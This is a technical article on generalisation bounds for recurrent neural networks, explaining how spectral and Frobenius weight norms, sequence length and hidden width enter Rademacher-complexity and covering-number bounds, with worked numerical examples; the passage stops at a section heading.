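# Generalisation bounds for recurrent neural networks: how weight norms and hidden width control excess risk

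## Recurrent networks, risk and the form of a generalisation bound

A recurrent neural network is a model for sequences such as sentences, speech recordings or series of sensor readings. It processes a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at every step to update a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises the sequence so far. Training fits those weights to a finite set of example sequences. A generalisation bound is an inequality that limits how much worse the trained network can do on new sequences than on the examples. In the bounds treated here, that limit depends on the size of the weights, the length of the hidden state (its width) and the number of examples.

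Generalisation bounds for recurrent networks go back to the 1990s. Chen, Li and Zhao (2019) report in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks* that early bounds covered either linear networks for two-class problems or networks whose output is the first coordinate of the hidden state. Later bounds cover networks closer to those people train in practice.

### The network and its unrolled form

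At step $t$ a vanilla recurrent network takes an input vector $x_t$ and computes

$$h_t = \sigma(U h_{t-1} + W x_t), \qquad y_t = V h_t, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The input $x_t$ has $d_x$ coordinates, the hidden state $h_t$ has $d_h$ and the output $y_t$ has $d_y$. So the recurrent matrix $U$ is $d_h \times d_h$, the input matrix $W$ is $d_h \times d_x$ and the output matrix $V$ is $d_y \times d_h$. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The equations come from Cheng, Huang and Ma (2024), *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Chen and colleagues also apply an activation function to the output.

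The network has $p = d_h^2 + d_h d_x + d_h d_y$ weights, regardless of sequence length. With $d_x = 100$, $d_h = 128$ and $d_y = 5$, this gives 29,824 weights.

Substituting the first equation into itself removes the recursion. After three steps,

$$y_3 = V\,\sigma\big(U\,\sigma(U\,\sigma(W x_1) + W x_2) + W x_3\big).$$

This is a feedforward network with three hidden layers, except that a new input enters at each layer and the layers share their matrices. A sequence of length $t$ gives a network of depth $t$. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) represents this sharing by drawing the unrolled network as a graph in which each connection points to an entry in a common parameter list.

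Letting the weights differ between time steps gives a larger network. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on recurrence in vision, calls this network a "super-model" because it contains the recurrent network as a special case. For three steps, the larger network has two separate recurrent matrices, three input matrices and one output matrix. Any bound that covers all such networks also covers the recurrent one, but this approach is wasteful because the number of free weights grows with $t$. Sharing weights also has a drawback, since a small change to one entry of $U$ alters nearly every layer at once.

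### The learning problem

The training set consists of $n$ labelled sequences. Sequence $i$ has inputs $x_{i,1}, \dots, x_{i,t}$, written together as $X_i$, and a label $z_i$, one of $K$ classes. The output has one coordinate per class, so $d_y = K$, and the network predicts the class with the largest coordinate. We write $f$ for the map from $X$ to the output after step $t$.

The $n$ sequences come independently from a single unknown distribution. Within a sequence the steps may depend on one another in any way at all, as the words of a sentence do. This suits a pile of film reviews by different people. It suits one long recording cut into consecutive pieces much less well, because each piece carries information about the next. Chen and colleagues describe the extension to dependent sequences as "largely open". Another line of work exploits stability, roughly the property that the influence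 of old inputs dies away. *From PAC bounds on the generalization error to PAC bounds on the parameter estimation error* (2026) takes it to a large class of nonlinear models, at the price of requiring bounded data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard name for guarantees that hold up to a small error and with high probability.)

### Risk, gap and excess risk

A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad a prediction is. The risk of a network is its expected loss on a new sequence, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the training set:

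$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), z)], \qquad \hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(X_i), z_i).$$

Nobody can compute the risk, since the distribution is unknown. The generalisation gap is $R(f) - \hat R(f)$, both taken for the same network.

Excess risk compares the trained network with the best attainable predictor, but authors define "attainable" differently. Kandasamy, in the university lectures *Statistical Learning Theory*, and Cheng and colleagues use the best predictor in the class under study, such as all recurrent networks of a given width with weights below a given size. The lecture notes *Learning theory from first principles* use the best of all measurable functions, including those that are not networks.

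Suppose a trained network errs on 5% of its training sequences and 12% of new ones, while the best network in its class errs on 9% of new sequences and the best possible rule on 6%. The generalisation gap is 7 percentage points, and the excess risk is 3 points relative to the best network in the class and 6 relative to the best possible rule. A small gap does not imply low error, since a network that always predicts the same label does about equally badly on old and new data. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) uses "excess risk" to mean the generalisation gap, test error minus training error.

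### Two ways to measure a matrix

The size of a weight matrix enters the bounds through two norms. The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm $\|A\|_2$ is the largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Frobenius norm of $A$ is $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 25} = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. Its spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$. The eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so the spectral norm is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$. The vector $(1, 1)$ attains this norm, since $A$ maps it to $(3, 9)$, which is about 6.71 times as long.

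The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm ($45 + 5 = 50$). The spectral norm is therefore never larger than the Frobenius norm, and the Frobenius norm of a $d_h \times d_h$ matrix is at most $\sqrt{d_h}$ times the spectral norm, or about 11.3 times at width 128. Chen and colleagues trained a network of this width on text from Wikipedia and found a spectral norm of 2.68 and a Frobenius norm of 13.68 for $U$, a factor of 5.1. This difference matters a good deal in a bound that multiplies the norm by itself once per time step.

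$B_U$, $B_W$ and $B_V$ are upper limits on the Frobenius norms of the three matrices, and $M_U$, $M_W$ and $M_V$ are upper limits on their spectral norms. The widths and some of these limits together define a class of networks, and the generalisation bounds apply to such classes.

### The ramp loss

The obvious loss for classification is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. It is awkward to analyse because it jumps: an arbitrarily small change in the weights can flip a prediction and move the loss from 0 to 1. The ramp loss replaces the jump by a slope. It depends on the margin, which is the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class,

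$$m = f(X)_z - \max_{j \neq z} f(X)_j .$$

The loss is 1 when $m \le 0$, falls as $1 - m/\gamma$ when $m$ goes from 0 to $\gamma$, and is 0 beyond that. The margin value $\gamma > 0$ sets how far the correct class's output must exceed the largest other output for the loss to be 0. If the outputs are 2.0, 1.4 and −0.3 and the first class is correct, then $m = 0.6$. With $\gamma = 1$ the loss is 0.4, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it is 0. If the second class is correct, $m = -0.6$ and the loss is 1.

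The ramp loss never exceeds 1 because it is flat for all negative margins, so a very wrong answer gets the same loss as a narrowly wrong one. The hinge loss is unbounded because it keeps rising as the margin becomes more negative. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is also unbounded. To cover these two losses, Cheng and colleagues have to assume that the network's outputs are bounded.

The ramp loss is at least 1 on every error, so the ramp risk is at least the probability of an error, and any upper bound on the ramp risk also bounds that probability. A larger $\gamma$ makes the slope $1/\gamma$ gentler, which lowers the complexity of the class as measured below, but it also raises the empirical risk because more training sequences fall short of the required margin.

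### Rademacher complexity

Training picks the network that fits the sample well, and the danger is that it has fitted noise. Rademacher complexity measures how far a class of functions is able to do that. Attach to each training example a random sign $\varepsilon_i$, equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half each, and see how well the best function in the class correlates with the signs. For a class $G$ and a sample $S = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$,

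$$\mathfrak{R}_S(G) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon \left[ \sup_{g \in G} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\, g(s_i) \right].$$

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of this quantity.

A class with one function has complexity 0, because there is no choice of function and the signs average out. Now consider the class $\{f, -f\}$, where $f$ takes only the values 1 and −1. One of the two functions always has a nonnegative correlation with the signs, so the supremum is the absolute value $\frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_i \varepsilon_i f(s_i)\right|$. Each product $\varepsilon_i f(s_i)$ is a fair random sign, so the complexity is the average distance of an $n$-step random walk from its start, divided by $n$. For $n = 2$ the walk ends at distance 2 half the time and at 0 otherwise, which gives 1/2. The complexity is 3/8 for $n = 4$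 and about 0.08 for $n = 100$, and for large $n$ it approaches $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$. At the other extreme, a class that can reproduce every pattern of signs has complexity 1 however large the sample (lecture slides *Rademacher Complexity*).

The two-function class gives a lower bound on the complexity of norm-limited classes. If such a class contains the network $f$, it also contains $-f$, because $V$ and $-V$ have the same norms. For networks with a single output, the complexity of the class therefore cannot fall faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ unless every network in it outputs zero. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* includes this as an exercise, in which the reader uses two simple functions to refute a fictional professor's bound of order $1/n$.

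### The standard inequality

Let the loss lie between 0 and $C$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the class of functions $(X, z) \mapsto \ell(f(X), z)$, one for each network $f$ in the class. Choose a failure probability $\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the training set, every network in the class satisfies

$$R(f) \;\le\; \hat R(f) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal{L}) + 3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

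The complexity here is that of the losses, not of the networks' raw outputs. Cheng and colleagues state the inequality in this form. The textbook chapter proves it for $C = 1$, and its proof accounts for both constants.

The proof treats the largest gap over the whole class as a function of the training set. Replacing one sequence changes this gap by at most $C/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function of independent variables that no single variable can change by much, then keeps the gap within $C\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its average, except with probability $\delta/2$. To bound that average, the proof introduces a second training set and replaces the risk with the average loss on that set. Swapping the $i$-th sequences of the two sets changes nothing on average, because both come from the same distribution. Deciding each swap by a coin toss puts a random sign in front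 of each difference of losses, and splitting the differences into their two halves gives a bound of twice the Rademacher complexity, averaged over training sets. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces that average with the complexity on the actual training set. This adds another $C\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, doubled because the bound contains twice the complexity, which brings the total coefficient to 3. Both the concentration steps and the swapping require the sequences to be independent.

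The last term is easy to evaluate. With $C = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.129 for $n = 1{,}000$ sequences and 0.041 for $n = 10{,}000$. Higher confidence increases it only slightly, since cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the term for ten thousand sequences to 0.058. The middle term is the hard part of any bound for recurrent networks.

The bound covers every network in the class because training chooses the network after seeing the data. For a single network fixed beforehand, the average loss on $n$ independent sequences is close to the risk, and no complexity term is necessary. Suppose there are ten training sequences and the labels are fair coin flips. A fixed classifier gets all ten right with probability 1 in 1,024. A class that can produce all 1,024 patterns of labels on those sequences always contains a classifier that gets all ten right, but the risk of that classifier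 is still one half. Kandasamy calls the guarantee for each fixed predictor pointwise convergence and the guarantee for all of them at once uniform convergence. Only uniform convergence covers a network chosen by training, and it does so for any training method. The class, including its norm limits, must still be fixed in advance. Setting the limits from the trained matrices requires a further step, such as applying the inequality to a grid of limits and dividing $\delta$ among them.

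A bound is vacuous when its right-hand side is at least as large as the largest possible loss. The ramp risk cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1.3 on it is true but uninformative. This happens easily. If a class can fit any labelling of the training set with full margin, its losses can form any pattern of zeros and ones. The complexity of $\mathcal{L}$ is then at least 1/2, and the bound, which includes twice that complexity, is at least 1. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, raises this as a general objection to Rademacher complexity for large neural networks, which often can fit random labels and yet do well on real ones. Wilson prefers bounds based on how far the trained network can be compressed, and cites one that limits the error of a model with millions of parameters to at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification test. The objection has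 most force against classes with no limit on the weights. If the norms are small enough, a network cannot fit every labelling with margin $\gamma$, but whether realistic norms are that small has to be checked numerically.

### Covering numbers

The usual way to evaluate the middle term for an infinite class is to replace the class with a finite one. The covering number at scale $\epsilon$ is the fewest functions needed so that every function in the class lies within distance $\epsilon$ of one of them. By Massart's lemma, a class of $N$ functions with values between −1 and 1 has complexity at most $\sqrt{2 \log N / n}$. Replacing the full class with its cover adds at most $\epsilon$ to the bound.

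The functions $x \mapsto wx$, with $w$ and $x$ between −1 and 1, can be covered at scale 0.1 by the ten functions with $w = -0.9, -0.7, \dots, 0.9$. For $n = 10{,}000$ this bounds the complexity by $0.1 + 0.021 = 0.121$. A cover ten times finer needs a hundred functions but gives a bound of $0.01 + 0.030 = 0.040$, because the bound depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm. The true complexity is at most $1/\sqrt{n} = 0.01$, and Dudley's integral, which combines covers at all scales, recovers this rate up to a constant. Applying the same method to a recurrent network requires knowing how much the output can change when the weights change slightly.

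## How weight norms limit the effect of changing the weights

Take two recurrent networks of the same shape, run both on the same sequence, and compare their outputs. If close weights always give close outputs, a finite grid of weight settings provides a finite cover of the whole class. For a single layer $y = \sigma(Wx)$ the comparison takes one line. Write $\rho$ for the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, the most by which $\sigma$ can magnify a difference between two inputs. It is 1 for tanh and for ReLU. Then

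$$\|\sigma(Wx) - \sigma(W'x)\| \le \rho\,\|(W - W')x\| \le \rho\,\|W - W'\|\,\|x\|.$$

Throughout, $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean norm of a vector and the spectral norm of a matrix, and the activation $\sigma$ is $\rho$-Lipschitz. Changing a layer's weights from $W$ to $W'$ changes its output by at most $\rho\,\|W - W'\|\,\|x\|$, so the bound is proportional to the size of the input $x$. Changing the input from $x$ to $x'$ changes the output by at most $\rho\,\|W\|\,\|x - x'\|$. Chen and colleagues use this single-layer case to introduce their proof. In a recurrent network both effects occur at every step, because the hidden state depends on the weights and is part of the next step's input. The first task is therefore to bound the size of the hidden state.

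### The size of the hidden state

Assume that every input vector satisfies $\|x_t\| \le B_x$ and that $\sigma(0) = 0$, which holds for tanh and ReLU. Define the growth factor $\beta = \rho M_U$, the most by which one recurrent step can magnify a difference between two hidden states. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\|h_t\| &= \|\sigma(U h_{t-1} + W x_t) - \sigma(0)\| \\
&\le \rho\,\|U h_{t-1} + W x_t\| \\
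&\le \rho\,\|U h_{t-1}\| + \rho\,\|W x_t\| \\
&\le \beta\,\|h_{t-1}\| + \rho M_W B_x .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line subtracts $\sigma(0)$, which is zero. The second applies the Lipschitz property, the third the triangle inequality, and the fourth the limits on the norms. Now set

$$c_t = 1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^{t-1}.$$

The claim is that $\|h_t\| \le \rho M_W B_x\, c_t$. At $t = 0$ the state is zero and the sum is empty, so the claim holds. If it holds at step $t-1$, then

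$$\|h_t\| \le \beta\,\rho M_W B_x\, c_{t-1} + \rho M_W B_x = \rho M_W B_x\,(1 + \beta c_{t-1}) = \rho M_W B_x\, c_t ,$$

which completes the induction. Each term of $c_t$ belongs to one input: the vector that entered $k$ steps ago has passed through $U$ $k$ times since, so it contributes at most $\rho M_W B_x \beta^k$.

No better bound is possible from these assumptions alone, because a ReLU network with a single hidden unit, recurrent weight $\beta$, input weight $M_W$ and constant input $B_x$ has a hidden state of exactly $M_W B_x c_t$. Tanh networks also have a separate bound, since each coordinate of the hidden state stays between −1 and 1.

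*Stabilizing Gradients for Deep Neural Networks via Efficient SVD Parameterization* (Zhang, Lei and Dhillon, 2018) gives an earlier bound for ReLU networks. That bound has the factor $t \max\{M_U^{t-1}, 1\}$ where the argument above has $c_t$, which is equivalent to replacing every term of the sum with the largest one. For 40 steps and $\beta = 1.1$, the factor is 1,646 instead of 443.

### Two networks on the same input

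Let the second network have weights $U'$, $W'$ and $V'$ within the same limits, and let $h'_t$ be its hidden state. Write $D_t = \|h_t - h'_t\|$. The two recurrent terms differ both in the matrix and in the state, and adding and subtracting $U'h_{t-1}$ separates the two differences:

$$U h_{t-1} - U' h'_{t-1} = (U - U')\,h_{t-1} + U'(h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1}).$$

With this identity,

$$\begin{aligned}
D_t &\le \rho\,\|U h_{t-1} - U' h'_{t-1} + (W - W')x_t\| \\
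&\le \rho\,\|U - U'\|\,\|h_{t-1}\| + \beta D_{t-1} + \rho B_x \|W - W'\| \\
&\le \rho^2 M_W B_x\, c_{t-1} \|U - U'\| + \beta D_{t-1} + \rho B_x \|W - W'\| .
\end{aligned}$$

The last line inserts the bound on the hidden state. So at each step the old difference grows by a factor of at most $\beta$, and the changed matrices add a new difference. The total after $t$ steps is

$$D_t \le \rho^2 M_W B_x\, b_t\, \|U - U'\| + \rho B_x\, c_t\, \|W - W'\|,$$

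$$b_t = 1 + 2\beta + 3\beta^2 + \dots + (t-1)\beta^{t-2}.$$

We prove this by induction, as before. Both states start at zero, so $D_0 = 0$. Substituting the claim for step $t-1$ into the recursion gives $W$ the coefficient $\beta c_{t-1} + 1 = c_t$. It gives $U$ the coefficient $\beta b_{t-1} + c_{t-1} = (\beta + 2\beta^2 + \dots + (t-2)\beta^{t-2}) + (1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{t-2})$, which equals $b_t$ after collecting powers of $\beta$.

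The coefficients in $b_t$ depend on how many times an input has passed through each weight matrix. An input that entered $k$ steps ago has passed $k$ times through $U$ and once through $W$. A change to $U$ alters all $k$ passes, and each altered pass leaves $k - 1$ factors of $\beta$ from the others, which gives $k\beta^{k-1}$. A change to $W$ leaves all $k$ factors of $\beta$ from $U$, which gives $\beta^k$.

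This is the product rule, and $b_t$ is the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $\beta$. The single-unit ReLU network again shows that the constant is right. With unit inputs, unit input weight and a recurrent weight of 1, its state after 40 steps is 40. Raising the recurrent weight by 1%, to 1.01, raises the state by 22%, to 48.9. Both networks must satisfy the limit, so $\beta = 1.01$, and the lemma bounds the change by 10.1, compared with the actual change of 8.9.

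### From the hidden state to the output

The output adds one more matrix. Splitting the difference in the same way,

$$\begin{aligned}
\|V h_t - V' h'_t\| &\le \|V - V'\|\,\|h_t\| + M_V \|h_t - h'_t\| \\
&\le L_V \|V - V'\| + L_W \|W - W'\| + L_U \|U - U'\| ,
\end{aligned}$$

$$L_V = \rho B_x M_W\, c_t, \qquad L_W = \rho B_x M_V\, c_t, \qquad L_U = \rho^2 B_x M_V M_W\, b_t .$$

These are the Lipschitz constants of the output with respect to each matrix. Cheng and colleagues state them with the Frobenius limits $B_W$ and $B_V$ in place of $M_W$ and $M_V$. The inequality also holds with all three distances measured in the Frobenius norm, because the spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its Frobenius norm.

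For example, let $\rho$, $B_x$, $M_W$, $M_V$ and $\beta$ all equal 1 and let $t = 40$. Then $L_V = L_W = 40$ and $L_U = 780$. If the output may change by at most 0.3, split equally among the three matrices, then $V$ and $W$ may each change by at most 0.0025 in norm, and $U$ by at most 0.00013. A grid of weight settings therefore has to be about twenty times finer in $U$ than in $V$ or $W$.

### Three cases for the growth factor

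When $\beta$ is below 1, $c_t$ never exceeds $1/(1-\beta)$ and $b_t$ never exceeds $1/(1-\beta)^2$, however long the sequence is. The influence of old inputs fades, so extra steps at the start of a sequence hardly affect the end. When $\beta = 1$, every input counts equally, with $c_t = t$ and $b_t = t(t-1)/2$. When $\beta$ is above 1, both sums grow exponentially. At $\beta = 1.1$, the powers of $\beta$ double about every seven steps.

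The table gives the values for 40 steps. Its last two columns show the factors that two earlier analyses use in place of $b_t$.

| $\beta$ | $c_t$ | $b_t$ | Chen and colleagues: $t\,c_t$ | Zhang and colleagues: $e\,t^2 \max\{\beta^{t-1}, 1\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 92 | 394 | 4,350 |
| 1 | 40 | 780 | 1,600 | 4,350 |
| 1.1 | 443 | 12,000 | 17,700 | 179,000 |

Chen and colleagues reach $t\,c_t$ by replacing the coefficients $1, 2, 3, \dots$ with $t$. This loosens the estimate by less than a factor of two at $\beta = 1.1$, but for $\beta$ below 1 the gap widens with sequence length, since $t\,c_t$ keeps growing while $b_t$ levels off. This barely affects their final bound, which depends on the constant only through a logarithm. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the trained weights, so the perturbed matrices may have larger norms than the originals. They limit each perturbation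 to a fraction $1/t$ of the matrix's norm, so over $t$ steps the excess compounds to a factor of at most $(1 + 1/t)^t$, which is less than $e \approx 2.72$.

Near $\beta = 1$, $c_t$ and $b_t$ change more gradually than the three cases suggest. At $\beta = 0.99$ their limits for long sequences are 100 and 10,000, but after 40 steps $c_t$ is 33 and $b_t$ is about 610, not far from their values at $\beta = 1$. Similarly, at $\beta = 1.025$, which is $1 + 1/t$ for this length, they are 67 and about 1,500. The effect of $\beta$ depends on its distance from 1 in units of $1/t$.

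Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent model stable if each step shrinks the difference between any two hidden states by at least some fixed factor. For a vanilla network, $\beta < 1$ guarantees this, but training alone does not ensure that $\beta < 1$. The recurrent matrix that Chen and colleagues trained has a spectral norm of 2.68, which makes $c_t$ about $6 \times 10^{23}$ over their 56 steps.

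When a recurrent step contains several layers, the product of their spectral norms replaces $M_U$, according to *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing* (2020), so three layers of norm 1.1 allow a growth factor of 1.33 per step. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) examined 30 trained networks that compute prefix sums (running totals) by repeatedly applying one block of convolutional layers, and found that the spectral norms of the block's reshaped weight matrices were typically above 1.

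### Spectral or Frobenius control of the recurrent matrix

The derivation uses only one property of $U$, the inequality $\|Uh\| \le M_U \|h\|$, which holds by the definition of the spectral norm. The inequality also holds with the Frobenius limit $B_U$ in place of $M_U$, since $B_U$ is never smaller. Cheng and colleagues first prove their bound this way, with $\rho B_U$ as the growth factor, then substitute the spectral norm to get a tighter version without changing the rest of the proof.

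Replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm can change $c_t$ by many orders of magnitude. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values equal 1. A $64 \times 64$ orthogonal matrix therefore has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm $\sqrt{64} = 8$, the square root of the sum of its 64 squared singular values. With tanh or ReLU and 40 steps, the spectral norm gives $c_t = 40$, while the Frobenius norm gives $(8^{40} - 1)/7$, or about $2 \times 10^{35}$.

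The Frobenius and spectral norms are equal only when a matrix has a single nonzero singular value. The stable rank, which is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, measures how much they differ. It is 1 for a matrix of rank one and 64 for the orthogonal example. For the network that Chen and colleagues trained, it is about 26 out of a possible 128, so a Frobenius analysis would be useless there too, since it would put $c_t$ near $10^{62}$.

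Limits on the Frobenius norm have the same consequence elsewhere in the theory of sequence models. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators* (Gao, Williams and Kutz, 2025) bounds the error of a $k$-layer network that forecasts a physical system $H$ steps ahead. If every layer has Frobenius norm at most $B$, the bound contains the factor $B^{k(H+1)}$.

The practical reason to use the Frobenius norm is that weight decay, a standard part of training, limits it. Weight decay adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss, and that sum is $\|U\|_F^2 + \|W\|_F^2 + \|V\|_F^2$. With cross-entropy loss and $K$ classes, a network whose weights are all zero assigns each class probability $1/K$ and has loss $\log K$. If training ends with a penalised loss no higher than this, the sum of squares is at most $(\log K)/\lambda$. For five classes and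 $\lambda = 0.01$, the sum is at most 161, so no Frobenius norm exceeds 12.7. The limit depends only on $K$ and $\lambda$, so it is known before training, as the standard inequality requires.

However, a limit of 12.7 does not help when the factor is raised to the power $t$. To guarantee $\beta \le 1$ by this argument, $\lambda$ would have to be at least $\log 5 \approx 1.6$, a very heavy penalty. This penalty would also exclude every orthogonal matrix of width 64, although these already have $\beta = 1$. Cheng and colleagues defend their Frobenius bound by arguing that spectral constraints are harder to impose during optimisation and that many applications add a squared-weight penalty anyway.

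Constraining the singular values of $U$ is harder, but still practical. Miller and Hardt compute them after every gradient step and reduce any that reach 1. On word prediction, their constrained vanilla network did slightly better than the unconstrained one, with a perplexity of 143.5 against 146.7 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better). On character prediction, it did slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues store $U$ as a product of reflections and a diagonal matrix of singular values, which lets them keep the singular values between $1 - r$ and $1 + r$. Longer sequences need a smaller $r$. With $r = 0.01$ and 300 steps, $c_t$ can still reach about 1,900, compared with 300 at $\beta = 1$.

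### Typical inputs and the worst case

All these constants are worst cases over sequences of input vectors of length at most $B_x$. These include sequences in which every input pushes the state in the direction that $U$ stretches most, whereas real inputs partly cancel one another.

*Recurrent neural networks* (Zucchet and Orvieto, 2024) works out the average case for a linear network in which each hidden unit has its own recurrent weight $u$ and is not connected to the others. For an infinitely long sequence of independent random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the paper's formulas give a root-mean-square hidden state of $1/\sqrt{1-u^2}$ and a root-mean-square derivative with respect to $u$ of $\sqrt{(1+u^2)/(1-u^2)^3}$. At $u = 0.9$, the hidden state is 2.3 and the derivative is 16, compared with worst-case limits of 10 and 100. At $u = 0.99$, they are 7.1 and 501, compared with limits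 of 100 and 10,000.

The averages are far smaller, but sensitivity to the recurrent weight still grows much faster than the state as $u$ approaches 1. Zucchet and Orvieto call this the curse of memory. They find that sensitivity increases most for recurrent weights and less for input and output weights, just as $b_t$ outgrows $c_t$. Making $U$ orthogonal prevents exploding gradients but does not remove this sensitivity. Correlation between inputs also affects the average case, which coincides with the worst case if all the inputs in a sequence are equal.

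A second source of slack lies in the matrix. Multiplying by $M_U$ at each step assumes that the state can point in the most-stretched direction every time, and a particular $U$ may make that impossible. Consider

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $U$ has spectral norm 2, so with ReLU the bound on the norm of the hidden state after 40 steps is about $10^{12} M_W B_x$. But the actual norm never exceeds $3 M_W B_x$, because $U$ moves the second coordinate into the first and erases the first, which removes every input from the state two steps after it arrives.

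The activation function also makes the bound looser, because tanh has slope 1 only at zero. At an input of 2 its slope is 0.07, so a recurrent step there shrinks most differences even if $M_U$ is well above 1. Miller and Hardt found that models which violate the norm condition often operate stably on the data they actually process. This stability cannot tighten a bound for a whole class, because any class that admits the matrix above based on its spectral norm also admits twice the identity matrix. A ReLU network with that recurrent matrix and positive inputs at least doubles its state at every step.

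## How hidden width enters: covering the set of weight matrices

The constants $L_U$, $L_W$ and $L_V$ bound how much the output changes when each weight matrix changes, so a finite cover of the matrices gives a finite cover of the networks. To cover the class $\mathcal{F}$ of networks at scale $\epsilon$, we cover the permitted matrices $U$, $W$ and $V$ in the Frobenius norm at scales $\epsilon/(3L_U)$, $\epsilon/(3L_W)$ and $\epsilon/(3L_V)$ respectively. Replacing each matrix of a network with the nearest one in its cover changes the output by at most $\epsilon/3$ per matrix, and so by at most $\epsilon$ in total, for any input sequence. The cover of $\mathcal{F}$ consists of all combinations of these matrices, so the sizes of the three matrix covers multiply and their logarithms add.

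Chen et al. and Cheng et al. both build their covers this way, but they use different arguments to count the matrices. Suppose we want to cover the set of matrices $A$ with $q$ entries and Frobenius norm at most $B$ at scale $\eta$. If $\eta \ge B$, the zero matrix alone is a cover, so we only need to consider $\eta < B$.

### Counting by volume

A matrix with $q$ entries is a point in $q$-dimensional space, so the matrices with Frobenius norm at most $B$ form a ball of radius $B$. Suppose we choose points in this ball, each more than $\eta$ from all the others, until no more fit. The chosen points form a cover because every matrix in the ball is within $\eta$ of at least one of them; otherwise, we could add that matrix as another point.

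Now put a small ball of radius $\eta/2$ around each chosen point. The small balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius $B + \eta/2$. Volume in $q$ dimensions scales as the $q$-th power of the radius, so the number of points is at most

$$\left(\frac{B + \eta/2}{\eta/2}\right)^{q} = \left(1 + \frac{2B}{\eta}\right)^{q}.$$

The logarithm of the count is $q \log(1 + 2B/\eta)$. If the class bounds only the spectral norm, by $M$, the same count holds with $B = M\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the smaller dimension of the matrix. Chen and colleagues use this form.

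Adding up the three matrices gives

$$\log N(\mathcal{F}, \epsilon) \le p \log\left(1 + \frac{6\Lambda}{\epsilon}\right), \qquad \Lambda = \max\{B_U L_U,\; B_W L_W,\; B_V L_V\}.$$

The number of weights $p$ multiplies the whole expression, while the norms, the sequence length and the scale appear only inside the logarithm. (Chen and colleagues bound each of the three exponents by $p$, so they have $3p$.)

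No other choice of matrices would give a much smaller cover. The balls of radius $\eta$ around the chosen matrices must fill the ball of radius $B$, so any cover has at least $(B/\eta)^q$ members. A smaller cover of the networks is possible in principle, because different weights can give the same function. For example, renumbering the hidden units changes the matrices but not the output. With 64 units there are $64!$ renumberings, so accounting for them would reduce the logarithm of the cover's size by about 205, which is negligible compared with its value of about 120,000 in the example below.

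### Counting by sparsification

The other argument approximates a matrix by an average of very simple ones. Take the matrix used earlier,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose entries sum to 12. Draw a position at random with probability proportional to its entry, so 3/12, 4/12 or 5/12, and form the matrix with 12 in that position and zeros elsewhere. On average this gives $A$. Three draws that hit each nonzero position once average to a matrix with three entries of 4, at distance $\sqrt{2}$ from $A$. Twelve draws that hit the positions 3, 4 and 5 times reproduce $A$ exactly.

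For a general matrix the draws also carry a sign, and the cover has to use one common height in place of 12. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the entries sum to at most $\sqrt{q}\,B$, so that height works for every matrix in the ball. If a matrix has a smaller sum, the unused probability goes equally to $+$ and $-$ in some position, where it cancels on average. The average of $k$ independent draws has an expected squared distance from $A$ of at most $qB^2/k$. Some outcome must do at least as well as the expectation, so $k = qB^2/\eta^2$ draws, rounded up, are enough to come within $\eta$. Each draw has $2q$ possible results, so there are at most $(2q)^k$ averages, and the logarithm of the count is

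$$\frac{q B^2}{\eta^2}\,\log(2q).$$

This is Maurey's sparsification lemma. Bartlett and colleagues adapted it to weight matrices from earlier work on linear predictors, and Cheng and colleagues take the formula from them. An average of draws may violate the norm limits, and the Lipschitz constants do not hold outside those limits. Replacing the average with the nearest permitted matrix fixes this without worsening the approximation, because the permitted matrices form a convex set and projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to its members.

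For the whole network the count becomes $\log N(\mathcal{F}, \epsilon) \le 9p\Lambda^2 \log(2q)/\epsilon^2$, where $q$ is now the number of entries in the largest matrix. It is proportional to $p$, like the volume count, but it grows with the square of the norms.

### Which count is smaller

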